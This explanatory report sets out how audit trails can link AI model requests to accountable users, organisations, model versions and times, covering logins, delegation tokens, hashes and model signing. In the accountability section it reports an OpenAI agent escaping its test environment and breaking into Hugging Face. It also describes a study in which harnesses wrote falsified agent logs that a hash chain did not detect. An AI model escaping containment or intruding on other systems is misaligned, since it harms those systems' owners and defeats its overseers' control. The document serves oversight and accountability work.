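# Audit trails that link AI model use to accountable users and times across organisations

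## The claim to be proved: who used which model, and when

An audit trail is a time-ordered set of records that lets someone reconstruct and check past events. Banks keep audit trails for payments, and hospitals keep them for patient files. Organisations that use large language models (AI programs that answer written requests with text or code) need them too, but most do not run the models themselves. They send requests to a model provider, often through intermediaries such as cloud platforms, and each company along the way keeps its own log. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) observed that when an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as email or a web browser) causes harm, investigators must establish which system was responsible and under whose authority it acted. It found that the technical frameworks for doing so were still at an early stage.

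Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a trail that covers a model's life cycle, from training data to release approvals and monitoring. In one of their scenarios, a bank's chat assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The complaint arrives months later, when the facts about versions, settings and approvals are scattered across configuration files and email threads.

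A narrower claim concerns a single use event, meaning one request to a model and the response, including a refusal. The claim is that this person, of this organisation, used this model at this time under this permission.

### One request, four parties

A security analyst may work at a bank that uses a restricted model, which the provider offers only to selected organisations because the model is good at finding weaknesses in software. In April 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic shared its Mythos model with a small group of partners that included Apple and Goldman Sachs, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*.

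An analyst at a bank signs in at work and types a request to an AI model. The request goes to the bank's gateway, a server that carries all of the bank's model traffic, then to a cloud platform that offers many companies' models, and finally to the model provider. Six months later, an investigator finds a request in the provider's log that looks like preparation for an attack on another company. It is stamped 14:03:07 UTC, and the investigator needs to find out who sent it.

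The bank is the analyst's home organisation, which means it knows the analyst and vouches for them. Its staff directory and login records show who holds which account and that someone signed in to the analyst's account that afternoon, but not what anyone asked a model.

The gateway counts as a separate party because another team or an outside vendor often runs it. According to AWS re:Post, a technical forum run by Amazon's cloud business, a gateway typically authenticates the user itself and then calls the cloud platform under its own identity. If the operator has configured the gateway to record the right fields, its log links the analyst's account to one outgoing request. The operator cannot see who was at the keyboard or which version of the model answered.

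The cloud platform's logs usually don't identify the individual analyst. Amazon's platform, Bedrock, logs the caller's identity, the time, the network address, the model's name and a request number for each call, as AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* shows with sample entries. But when a gateway calls Bedrock on behalf of many users, the recorded caller is the gateway's own role, a software identity with permissions attached, according to AWS's *Track usage and costs in Amazon Bedrock*. All the bank's analysts then appear as one caller. The gateway can prevent this by opening a separate session for each user or by writing the user's name into each request's metadata, but the metadata is optional, and AWS's *Frequently asked questions* confirm that Bedrock accepts calls without it. The platform may also lack the text of the exchange, because AWS leaves the logging of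 full requests and responses off by default.

The model provider is best placed to say which model answered. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, assume a provider that logs each call's input, output, time, session and account. This provider sees only what passes through its own interface, so it cannot see the user's tools or any processing before the request arrived. The account logged for the request at 14:03:07 may be the bank's, or only the cloud platform's. Under zero data retention, the provider discards prompts and responses after answering.

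The US standards agency NIST describes this pattern in its catalogue of security controls, in wording that Open Security Architecture reproduces, and it does not imply negligence. Preserving a person's identity across organisations can reduce performance and privacy, so the first system often records the individual, while later systems record only that the request came from an authorised individual. An investigator who starts from the provider's log must therefore work backwards through three other sets of records. This is easy if all four parties recorded the same identifier for the request. Otherwise, the investigator must match entries by time, which is difficult because a busy gateway may have sent dozens of requests in the same second.

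### Five links and what one break does

The claim about the analyst rests on five links, and each can fail while the others hold.

| Link | What must be true | How it could fail at 14:03:07 |
|---|---|---|
| Person to account | The analyst was using the analyst's account | A colleague had borrowed the login |
| Account to organisation | The account belonged to someone then working for the bank | A contractor's account stayed open after the contract ended |
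| Organisation to request | This request left the bank through that account | The gateway used one role for 200 staff and kept no entry per user |
| Request to model version | The restricted model, in a known version, answered | The log holds a product name that the provider later moved to a newer version |
| Event to time | The exchange took place when the log puts it | The gateway's clock ran slow, so the nearest entry belongs to someone else |

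An access grant is a recorded permission for named people or an organisation to use a given model for given purposes. To tell whether a grant covered a particular use, an investigator needs to know who the user was, whom they worked for, which model answered, and whether the grant was in force at the time. If any of these facts is missing, the grant alone cannot show that the use was permitted.

The claim holds only if every link holds, so it is no stronger than its weakest link and usually weaker. If an investigator were 95% sure of each of the five links, and the links failed independently, confidence in the whole claim would be 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77%. In practice, failures occur together. For example, a shared gateway role with no per-user log breaks all the links back to the person at once.

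A broken link leaves the claim unproved but does not prove it false. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) sets out a method that keeps these outcomes separate. Before anyone looks at the records, the parties fix the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes each one, and the rule for deciding. The verdict is "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable", and an undecidable verdict includes the name of the missing record. In Zhao's constructed example, a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's log has only three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account, so who sent it is undecidable. Likewise, if the bank's gateway log for that afternoon has vanished, the investigator should find the claim about the analyst undecidable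 and report the lost log as a separate failing.

Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that an unauthorised group had gained access to Anthropic's restricted model, in part because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment. If the press accounts are right, a log of permitted accounts would have given little warning, because the group got in partly through a contractor's access.

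### Authentication and authorisation

The link from person to account depends on authentication, which establishes that whoever is signing in controls the secrets tied to the account, such as a password or a cryptographic key (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025). *Digital Identity Guidelines*, their NIST rules for US government systems, sets three levels of strength, the highest of which requires two separate factors and a key that nobody can copy out of its device. The protections at every level address theft but not a user who willingly hands over the secrets, which the document says very few technical controls can detect. The bank's login record therefore supports the statement "someone who controlled the analyst's credentials signed in". Showing that this person was the analyst takes other evidence, such as door records that put the analyst in the building.

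Authorisation determines what an account may do once someone has signed in. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* defines access control as granting or denying specific requests to use information and services. Authentication and authorisation can fail independently. A gateway can identify an analyst correctly and still pass on a request that the analyst's access grant does not cover, and a log can record a request as "allowed" without identifying who made it. Federated login lets a person sign in to one organisation's service with an account held at another, so the result of authentication passes between organisations.

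### Hashes, signatures and attestations

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns an input of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. SHA-256 is designed to make it infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash or to recover an unknown input from its hash. If the gateway and the provider each store the hash of the analyst's request, an investigator can confirm that both handled the same text without reading it. An intermediary that adds even one line of instructions changes the hash, so the parties must agree on exactly which bytes to hash. A hash also hides a short, predictable request poorly, because anyone can hash likely guesses and compare the results.

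To make a digital signature, the signer uses a private key to compute a value from the data, or more often from its hash. Anyone can check this value with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this data. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal analysis of liability for AI agents, builds on this property, since investigators could trace a signed action to a key, and from the key through a chain of delegation to a human principal. But the signature identifies only the holder of the key. If the bank's gateway signs every request with one key, the signature identifies the gateway and doesn't help investigators find the analyst.

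An attestation is a signed statement by an identified party that something is true. The bank might sign a statement that the account behind a given request belonged to an employee covered by a given access grant. The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since. Whether the statement is true depends on the bank's knowledge and honesty.

Hardware can sign attestations too. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a design for agencies that use AI to assess funding applications, in which a protected area of a processor signs a bundle of facts about each evaluation. An outsider who has the bundle, a list of approved components and the chip maker's certificates can check that the approved model and prompt were loaded, that the output has not changed, that the file evaluated is the file submitted, and that the timestamp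 comes from a trusted authority. For the request at 14:03:07, these checks would help establish the model version and the time, but they would not identify a person.

### When a log becomes evidence

Engineers write ordinary logs to find faults and bill customers. Rules about what logs must contain make them more useful. FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, publishes NIST controls in *Audit and Accountability (AU)* that require each audit record to establish what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome and who was involved. A record can have all those fields and still be false, but only the fullest of FedRAMP's three sets of requirements also includes a requirement for "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting for one, performed certain actions.

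*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) separates audit records from logs by four properties: a fixed structure, completeness by design, protection that exposes tampering, and usefulness even when some information is missing. Protection against tampering does little on its own to stop whoever writes the records from leaving things out, though it gets most of the attention.

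In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested harnesses, the software that runs an AI agent and records what it did. They gave one harness a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, and then made the harness write false records. It omitted the model's reply in 14 runs and added an invented sentence in another 14. The chain verified in all 28, because it shows only that nobody changed the record after the harness wrote it. Records can also be incomplete without bad intent. In 19 of 28 runs, a widely used harness, run as released, saved records that lacked tool calls the model had made. None of the sixteen agent frameworks the researchers audited kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

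Dai and colleagues detected altered records by keeping a separate ledger, outside the harness, of what passed between harness and model. They compared this ledger with the harness's record in both directions. On one set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The model provider's stored copies matched the ledger exactly.

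The study concerned agent software, but a bank's gateway is in a similar position. The cloud platform and the model provider can independently record what the gateway sent and when, but they cannot independently confirm the analyst's name. If the gateway writes the name into the request's metadata and both companies store it, all three logs will agree, but only because the other two copied the name from the gateway. Independent evidence for the name has to come from elsewhere in the bank, such as a login system that the gateway's operators cannot edit.

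### Whose account, and who answers

Attribution connects a use event to an account, while accountability concerns who answers for that event. NIST's glossary defines "accountability" both as the ability to trace an entity's actions uniquely to that entity and as an individual's answerability to a proper authority. For accountability, Ojewale and colleagues ask for identifiable actors, a way to question them, and the possibility of consequences. Records support all of this, but questioning people and imposing consequences take more than records.

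The sender of a request and the person accountable for it differ most often when software acts for people. Suppose an analyst gives an agent a long task, and that agent hands part of it to a second agent, which sends the request. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that names the second agent but omits the first, so a reader can identify the immediate actor but cannot trace the chain of responsibility. *SARC* (2026), a governance framework for such systems, would have every log entry record the whole chain, including the person or organisation that started it, the agent that planned the action, the agent that carried it out, the tool and the authority in force.

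The accountable user is the natural person who answers for the use event, whether they typed the request or set an agent to work. Here, that is the analyst. If the agents run under a service account that nobody owns, an audit trail can correctly attribute the event to that account without identifying an accountable person. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) therefore lists a designated human owner as a requirement separate from an attributable identity.

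Organisations answer for use events as well. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in its own evaluation, but according to Chocron and colleagues, the attack was attributed only when the two investigations connected. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over alleged unsafe testing, including that intrusion, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) calls for a reliable path, subject to due process, from an agent's action to a definite legal principal. For the bank's request, that principal might be the bank itself, whatever the bank then decides about its analyst.

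Zhao stresses that even a complete set of records does not establish intent or legal responsibility. The trail could show that the analyst's account sent the request under a valid grant, but the investigator would have to ask to find out whether the analyst was planning an attack or testing a supplier's defences at the supplier's request.

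## Identifying the user across organisations

Only the bank can tell the gateway, the cloud platform and the model provider who the analyst is. If the analyst signs in through a browser, the bank's login server can pass on the analyst's identity in a signed message. Many requests come from a program or an AI agent without anyone signing in, and these need other mechanisms.

### A federated login, step by step

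Most federated logins use one of two standards. SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language), whose current version dates from 2005, remains common in universities and large companies. OpenID Connect is newer and extends OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving software limited access to an account. ITU's *OpenID Connect Core 1.0* (2025) made OpenID Connect an international telecommunications recommendation.

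Suppose an outside vendor runs the bank's gateway, and the analyst signs in to it with a bank account. The bank is then the identity provider, which vouches for the user, and the gateway is the relying party, which accepts the bank's word. In the variant of the protocol that suits web servers, which the OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Connect Core 1.0* sets out, the login runs as follows:

1. The analyst opens the gateway's web page. The gateway redirects the browser to the bank's login server with a request that contains the gateway's own identifier.
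2. The login server authenticates the analyst, for example with a password and a security key. The gateway never sees either.
3. The login server sends the browser back to the gateway with a short code.
4. The gateway sends this code straight to the login server and receives an ID token, which is a signed statement about the login.
5. The gateway checks the token and reads the analyst's identifier from it. It then opens a session, usually by storing a cookie (a small secret value) in the browser.

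The ID token passes directly between the two servers, so malicious software in the browser cannot intercept it. In SAML, the browser usually carries the signed statement itself, called an assertion, from the login server to the service. The service checks the signature against a certificate it already trusts.

### What the fields of a token establish

An ID token and a SAML assertion contain much the same information under different names.

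| Field (OpenID Connect; SAML) | What a valid value establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (`iss`; `Issuer`) | The bank's login server made the statement | How carefully the bank checked who the analyst was |
| Subject (`sub`; `NameID`) | Which account signed in | Who was at the keyboard |
| Audience (`aud`; `Audience`) | The bank made the statement for this gateway | Whether the user went on to send a request |
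| Time of login (`auth_time`; `AuthnInstant`) | When someone last proved control of the account's credentials | Who used the session afterwards |
| Login method (`amr` and `acr`; `AuthnContextClassRef`) | How the user signed in, such as a password plus a one-time code | Whether both parties read the value in the same way |

An ID token must include the time the server issued it, but the time of login is optional unless the relying party asks for it. The two times can be hours apart, because a user who has already signed in to the bank's systems gets new tokens without signing in again. If the analyst logged in at 08:56 and opened the gateway at 13:58, an investigator who mistook the token's issue time, 13:58, for the time of login would conclude that someone had entered the analyst's password five minutes before the request. The gateway can prevent this mistake by setting a maximum age for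 the login. With a limit of one hour, the login server has to authenticate the analyst again at 13:58 and include the new login time in the token.

The fields for the login method are optional too, and most of their values mean only what the parties have agreed. A gateway operator who wants to show later that analysts logged in with two factors has to agree on the values with the bank beforehand.

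No field in the ID token records what happens after the login. The expiry time limits how long the gateway may accept the token, but the OpenID Foundation treats the length of the session as a separate matter. If malware copies the session cookie from the analyst's laptop at noon, a thief can send requests until the session ends, and the analyst's ID token will still be genuine. The evidence for the request at 14:03:07 is that someone signed in to the analyst's account at 08:56 and that the request came through that login's session. To link the request to the session, the gateway must log a session identifier with every request. Asking for a fresh login before each use of a restricted model gives a thief less time but is less convenient for users.

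### Trust between institutions that have no contract

The bank and the gateway's vendor can exchange keys when they sign their contract. But a researcher at a Portuguese university may want to log in to a service at a Japanese laboratory that has no agreement with the university. eduGAIN, operated by the European research network organisation GÉANT, makes such logins possible. Each university or service joins a federation in its own country and accepts that federation's rules. The federation publishes a signed list of its members, with the addresses and public keys of their login servers and services. eduGAIN combines these lists and republishes them, so the laboratory can use the university's public key to check the signature on the researcher's login.

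A valid signature identifies the university but does not show how carefully the university checked the researcher's identity. REFEDS (2023), a group of research and education federations, therefore publishes an assurance framework. An institution that uses it must first meet five baseline expectations: it must run its login server with the organisation's authority, trust that server for access to its own systems, publish a contact who responds to problems, protect user information, and keep its entry in the federation's list accurate. It can then attach a grade for identity proofing, the check on who someone is before they get an account.

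| Grade | What the institution checks | What it must record |
|---|---|---|
| Low | That the applicant is a human being who controls a contact address; the applicant's name may be self-declared | When it checked the person, to what grade, and later changes to credentials or contact details |
| Medium | Identity evidence that appears genuine and appears to belong to the applicant | Also which attributes it validated |
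| High | Also any security features in the evidence, and confirmation from a trusted source that the identity exists | Also values that uniquely identify the person |

The right-hand column matters most to an investigator. At the high grade, the institution holds enough information to identify a specific person months later, unless its retention rules have deleted the record. At the low grade, it may hold only an email address and a name that the user made up. According to an interview published by InCommon, the US research federation, the high grade requires essentially the same checks as the second of NIST's three levels of identity proofing, but is less prescriptive because it has to work across countries.

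The framework also has a grade called "local-enterprise", which depends on how much risk the institution itself is willing to accept. An institution may claim it for users whose accounts would be good enough for its critical internal systems, such as those that manage spending or staff data. A bank could probably make an equivalent claim about its analysts without any new procedure, since it already trusts their accounts with its own systems. The model provider would then have to decide whether to accept the same level of risk as the bank.

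These grades describe enrolment, which may have happened years before the login. A carefully checked researcher may still sign in with a weak password. GÉANT's *What is RAF* therefore recommends more than one authentication factor with Espresso, a bundle of claims that includes the high grade. It accepts a single factor with Cappuccino, which requires only the medium grade. REFEDS also requires every claim to concern one living person, so an institution cannot truthfully make any of these claims about a shared account.

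The meaning of a "high" grade also depends on the framework's version. Under the first version, an institution could justify the grade by either of two outside standards, and the service had no way to tell which. Version 2.0 has its own criteria, but institutions may keep making claims under the old ones. A separate marker distinguishes the two versions, so a service that stores "high" without the marker has no record of which version's criteria applied.

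How reliably an account identifies a user's organisation depends on how quickly the login server is updated after the user leaves. The framework lets an institution promise that a user's status, such as "employee", will match its staff records within 31 days or one working day of a change. That period begins when the personnel office updates its records, which may be weeks after the person leaves. The promise also covers only five categories (faculty, student, staff, employee and member), so it excludes a contractor listed under any other category.

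### A different name for the same person at each service

The subject field can hold a pairwise identifier instead of a name or an email address. OpenID Connect and SAML both support these identifiers, which differ for each service even when the person is the same. The login server can make one simply by hashing together the service's host name, the person's internal account number and a secret value that only the login server holds. The gateway always receives the same string for the analyst, and an unrelated service receives a different one. Even if the two companies pool their logs, they cannot use these strings to work out that they share a user.

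This protects the analyst from being profiled across services, but it also stops an investigator from joining the logs directly. Suppose the bank's staff use a second AI service alongside the gateway, and the investigator wants to know whether the same person sent suspicious requests to both. Only the bank can answer, by computing or looking up both identifiers. It can still do this after closing the analyst's account only if it has kept the account number and the secret, or a table of the identifiers it issued. Otherwise, nobody can trace the old log entries to the analyst.

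Readable login names are easy to match, but some institutions reassign a departed user's login name to someone new. REFEDS allows this for one common type of login name after at least a year, provided that the institution declares the practice. An investigator who looks up the name from an eighteen-month-old log entry in today's directory could therefore accuse the wrong person. REFEDS forbids reassigning its other identifiers, including pairwise ones, so they are safer for a long-lived record.

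### API keys and workload identity federation

Most programs that call a model send an API key instead of logging in. The key is a secret string that the model provider issues to a customer, and anyone who holds it can use it, usually until someone revokes it. Companies often put one key into a shared application, and the provider then attributes every request to that key. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare launches Identity-Aware AI Gateway to track who is using AI* (2026) quotes a security engineer at the freight company Flexport as saying that such keys make it "almost impossible to tell who is using an AI service". The problem is large, since *Who Governs the Machine?* puts the ratio of machine identities to human ones in companies at more than 80 to 1.

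Workload identity federation replaces the stored key with a kind of federated login for workloads, which are running programs such as the bank's gateway. The cloud system that runs the program gives it a short-lived signed token that identifies it. The program presents this token to the model provider, which checks the signature and compares the token's contents with rules the customer has set. If they match, the provider returns an access token. In Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, the access token lasts an hour by default and lets the program act as a service account, a named identity with no email address, password or human login. OpenAI's access tokens last at most an hour, according to its *Workload identity token exchange*.

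This strengthens the audit trail's link between organisation and request. The provider can establish which program at the bank obtained the token, and a stolen token soon stops working. By default, Anthropic also rejects a reused identity token if it carries a unique number, which hinders a thief who has copied one. But the service account represents a program, so the 200 analysts behind the gateway still appear as one caller.

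Administrators may be unable to tell even which program used a model. Both companies let one rule match every workload whose name begins the same way, and all of those workloads then act as the same service account. According to OpenAI's *Workload identity federation*, an automated job in Codex, the company's coding agent, can run as a service account or as a ChatGPT user. If the administrator chooses a user, the account name alone doesn't show whether a person or a program was at work. OpenAI recommends a dedicated identity for each application, which is good advice for customers who want a usable trail.

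Intermediaries add another token exchange. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many model providers, accepts a customer's workload token and issues its own token in return, as OpenRouter's *Workload identity federation* describes. That token identifies the customer's program to OpenRouter, but the model provider learns the program's identity only if OpenRouter passes it on by some other means.

### A token for the analyst's agent

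When an agent works for the analyst, the record needs to identify both. The internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes two ways for software to act for someone. With impersonation, the agent's token makes it indistinguishable from the analyst. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token names the analyst as the person it represents. Impersonation is simpler to set up, but a log built from such tokens would show only the analyst, as if the analyst had typed every request.

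To get a delegation token, the agent's software sends the bank's authorisation server, which issues access tokens, a subject token identifying the analyst and an actor token identifying the agent. The server validates both tokens and checks whether the agent may act for the analyst. The subject token can grant this permission in advance through a "may_act" field, which lists who may act for the analyst. The server then issues the delegation token, whose "act" (actor) field names the agent.

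In the earlier example, the analyst set a planning agent to work, and that agent handed part of the task to a second agent, which sent the request. If the request went out at 14:03:07 UTC on 2 June 2026, the second agent's token might contain the following, with short names in place of full addresses:

```json
{
  "iss": "login.bank.example",
  "aud": "gateway.bank.example",
  "jti": "token-58c1",
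  "iat": 1780408970,
  "exp": 1780409270,
  "sub": "analyst-7f3a",
  "scope": "restricted-model.request",
  "act": {
    "sub": "scanning-agent-02",
    "act": {
      "sub": "planning-agent-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The bank's server issued this token for the gateway at 14:02:50, and it expires five minutes later (the standard counts time in seconds from the start of 1970). The subject is still the analyst. The outer "act" field identifies the current agent, which is the scanning agent, and the inner one identifies the previous agent, which is the planning agent. The "scope" field limits the token to requests to the restricted model. The "jti" field holds the token's unique ID, which the gateway can log with the request.

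This token is much better evidence than a shared key. It shows that the bank's server allowed the scanning agent to act for the analyst, but the analyst may not have wanted this particular request or known about it. The history of earlier agents is only as reliable as the server that recorded it, since the standard does not require each agent to sign its own step. Jones and colleagues class earlier actors as informational, so a gateway must not use them to decide whether to allow a request. It should still log them so an investigator can trace how the task passed from the analyst to the agent that sent the request.

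Unless the bank adds protection, anyone who copies the agent's token can use it until it expires. If the bank cancels the analyst's own token, the agent's token may also keep working, because under the standard, cancelling one does not automatically cancel the other. Giving the agent's token a short lifetime limits the damage in both cases.

Proposals to fill these gaps were circulating in 2026 at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, observes that agents increasingly act for people across organisational boundaries, but that existing specifications offer no consistent way to represent this. The draft would give every token separate fields for the registered application, the person or organisation that authorised the action, and the actor that carries it out. It would also label each by type of entity,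 so that software could tell an AI agent from a human assistant without guessing from the name.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six formats for recording the earlier agents in a chain. They differ in whether the chain is merely declared or can be verified cryptographically, and in whether the token discloses all of it, part of it, or only an actor. The choice of how much to disclose involves the same conflict as pairwise identifiers. A bank may want to hide from an outside provider how its internal agents are organised, but an investigator who starts at the provider then needs the bank's records to recover the full chain. This document and McGuinness's are both individual drafts with no standing as standards, and McGuinness's was due to lapse on 1 November 2026 unless renewed. According to *Who Governs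 the Machine?*, NIST also began a project on the identity of software and AI agents in 2026.

The providers' login systems do not yet pass this information on. OpenAI bases its workload exchange on the same standard but lists no parameter for an actor token, which the standard requires for delegation. The resulting access token has the powers of a service account. A bank could try to map each analyst to a separate service account, but OpenAI allows at most 50 mappings for each registered identity provider, too few for 200 analysts.

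### Passing the user's identifier to the provider

The gateway can still identify the analyst in the request, using an optional field called `safety_identifier` in OpenAI's interface or `metadata.user_id` in Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Safety checks* asks customers to send a stable value for each end user, and to hash the email address or internal user number so that OpenAI receives no personal information. The value does not carry over between sessions or between OpenAI's interfaces, so the application has to send it every time. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* also lets customers decide whether to send an identifier, and asks them to hash it.

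An ordinary hash protects a work email address poorly, because anyone with a list of the bank's staff can guess the input. A keyed hash, which mixes in a secret that only the bank holds, prevents this. The bank can recompute the value for any employee when an investigator asks, if it keeps every key it has used and the date of each change.

Sending OpenAI an identifier for each user can limit a suspension to one person. If OpenAI's systems detect suspicious cybersecurity activity and the customer has sent no identifiers, OpenAI may suspend access for the whole organisation, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*. If each user has an identifier, it may suspend only the person concerned, after human review and warnings. For serious policy violations, OpenAI can block an identifier completely and currently has no way to unblock it. If three analysts shared an account, a block caused by one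 would remove access for all three. OpenAI also relies on the customer to stop a blocked user from returning under a new identifier.

The field holds only the gateway's claim about the user, as does a name in the request's metadata, so an investigator still needs the login record behind it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* allows a session ID for visitors who have not logged in, and that ID might not be traceable to any person.

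Identity-aware gateways link each request to a user's login. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, launched one in August 2026. According to SiliconANGLE, it authenticates each request against the customer's existing login system, checks the user's device, and writes the verified identity into the request log. A bank using the gateway no longer has to hand out shared keys, and it can match the gateway's log entries with its own login records.

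Small configuration details can still make the identifier in the gateway's log differ from the one in the provider's. Vercel, a cloud company, runs a gateway that puts one identifier into the field each provider uses, including when Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud serves the model. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, one of the gateway's interfaces cuts values after 64 characters. A SHA-256 hash is usually written as exactly 64 characters, so if a bank added "bank-" to the front, the last five characters would be lost and a search of the provider's log for the full value would find nothing. If an application sets a provider's own field directly, that value overrides the gateway's general one. A bank that relies on the identifier should have its gateway replace any value the application supplies with one derived from the verified login.

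When an agent sends a request, the bank has to choose whom to identify, because each of these fields holds a single value. The providers ask for the end user, so the bank would enter the analyst's identifier for the request that the scanning agent sent. The provider's log could then be traced to the analyst but would not identify either agent. Only the gateway could record the agents' involvement, by keeping the agent's token, or at least the token's number and the names in it, with the entry for 14:03:07.

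## Establishing which model and software were used

The gateway's log can link the request at 14:03:07 to the analyst, but it records only the name of the model that the gateway requested. How much more the bank can establish depends on who runs the model. An organisation that runs a model itself can check the model's files against signed records of their origin. The bank never receives the restricted model's files, so it needs evidence from the provider or has to test the model's answers.

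### Where a model file came from

Suppose the gateway also runs a small model that checks whether outgoing requests contain customer data. A software vendor trained this model and published it as a file, which the bank downloaded. Software provenance is signed information about who produced such a file, how, and from what.

in-toto, an open framework for these records, has a common format called a statement. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, the subject identifies the file by its hash, the predicate type identifies the kind of claim, and the predicate contains the claim itself. The file's name is optional, and software matches the subject by hash alone. A renamed copy of the file therefore still matches, while a file with the right name and different contents does not.

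SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification for protecting software from tampering while people write and build it, uses this format for build provenance. Its current version, which SLSA (2025) released in November 2025, added rules for writing and reviewing source code. A build usually turns source code into a program, but the vendor could describe a training run in the same way. The statement for the screening model might look like this, with short names in place of web addresses and most of each hash left out:

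```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto-statement-v1",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "screening-model.safetensors",
    "digest": { "sha256": "9f2c..." }
  }],
  "predicateType": "slsa-provenance-v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "model-training",
      "externalParameters": { "repository": "vendor/screening", "ref": "release-3" },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "name": "training-set", "digest": { "sha256": "41b7..." } }
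      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "vendor-training-platform" },
      "metadata": { "finishedOn": "2026-03-04T17:20:00Z" }
    }
  }
}
```

The external parameters are the inputs that a user of the build platform chose, and whoever verifies the file has to compare them with the values they expected. If the bank had approved "release-3", it should reject a file built from any other release. The builder field identifies the platform that ran the build and wrote the record. SLSA treats that platform and its operators as trusted, so the record is only as reliable as they are. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders on the company's build platform inserted malicious code during each build. A platform compromised this way could sign provenance that omits the inserted code. The list of dependencies is also only best-effort, even at the third build level, so the vendor could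 leave out a training dataset without breaking SLSA's rules.

### How Sigstore ties a signature to a login

With ordinary signatures, the vendor has to protect a private key for years, and its customers have to find the right public key. Sigstore, an open-source project, replaces the long-lived key with a login. As Sigstore's *Overview* describes it, signing runs as follows:

1. The vendor's signing software creates a new pair of keys. An employee or an automated training job logs in through OpenID Connect and receives an identity token.
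2. The software sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate, which links the public key to the email address, service account or automated job in the token.
4. The software signs the file with the private key and then discards the key.
5. The software enters the file's hash, the signature and the certificate in Rekor, a public append-only log.

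The bank's software later checks the signature against the public key in the certificate, compares the identity with the one it expects, and confirms that Fulcio issued the certificate and that Rekor contains the entry. It also has to confirm that the signing took place before the certificate expired, which requires a trustworthy time. In Rekor's first version, the time comes from the log's own clock and the append-only structure doesn't protect it, so it could change undetected, according to Sigstore's *Timestamps*. With the second version, the signing software gets a signed timestamp from a separate authority. That version also stores no attestations and has no search index, as Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* explains, so the vendor and the bank should keep the signed records alongside the file.

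If every check passes, the bank can show that someone or something able to log in as, say, the vendor's release account signed the file with this hash at 17:31 UTC on 4 March 2026. The signature does not show who has run the file since, whether the model works as advertised, or even where the bank got the file. McCann (2026), in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, points out that a file uploaded to two registries (download services for software) carries identical signatures in both.

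An attacker who takes over the vendor's release account can obtain a genuine certificate, because Fulcio accepts a valid login token as sufficient proof of identity. The theft leaves a trace in a public log, but Sigstore's *Security model* makes account owners responsible for checking it. Monitoring the log could also help a vendor catch an employee who releases an unapproved model in the company's name, and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends it for this purpose.

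### Signing a whole model and listing its parts

A model is usually a set of files. The weights, which are the numbers set during training, may fill dozens of them. Others hold the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model processes. Changing any of these files can change the model's answers. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released tools for signing models (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). It released its signature format in June. The signer lists every file with its hash and signs the list with either Sigstore or a conventional key. The chipmaker NVIDIA says it signs each model version in this format.

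The signed list identifies the model's exact contents but records little about its history. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) lists training data, model version and the hardware used as planned additions to the format. A bank that wants to link a hash to "release 3" needs another signed record, such as the build provenance above.

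Checking the signature at download also leaves a gap, because someone could replace the file before the gateway loads it. Checking at every load closes most of that gap but takes time. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing GPT2-XL, which is small by today's standards at 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. They made verification up to 269 times faster by moving the hashing to the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model. If the bank's gateway logged the result of such a check each time it started, an investigator could find out which screening model was in memory at 14:03:07.

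A software bill of materials lists a program's components. SPDX and CycloneDX are the two common formats, and an AI bill of materials can include models as components. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, the bank can use these lists to find which of its systems contain it. But according to *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), the lists do not record which session with an AI agent produced a change, which model and tools the agent used, or whether a person reviewed the result.

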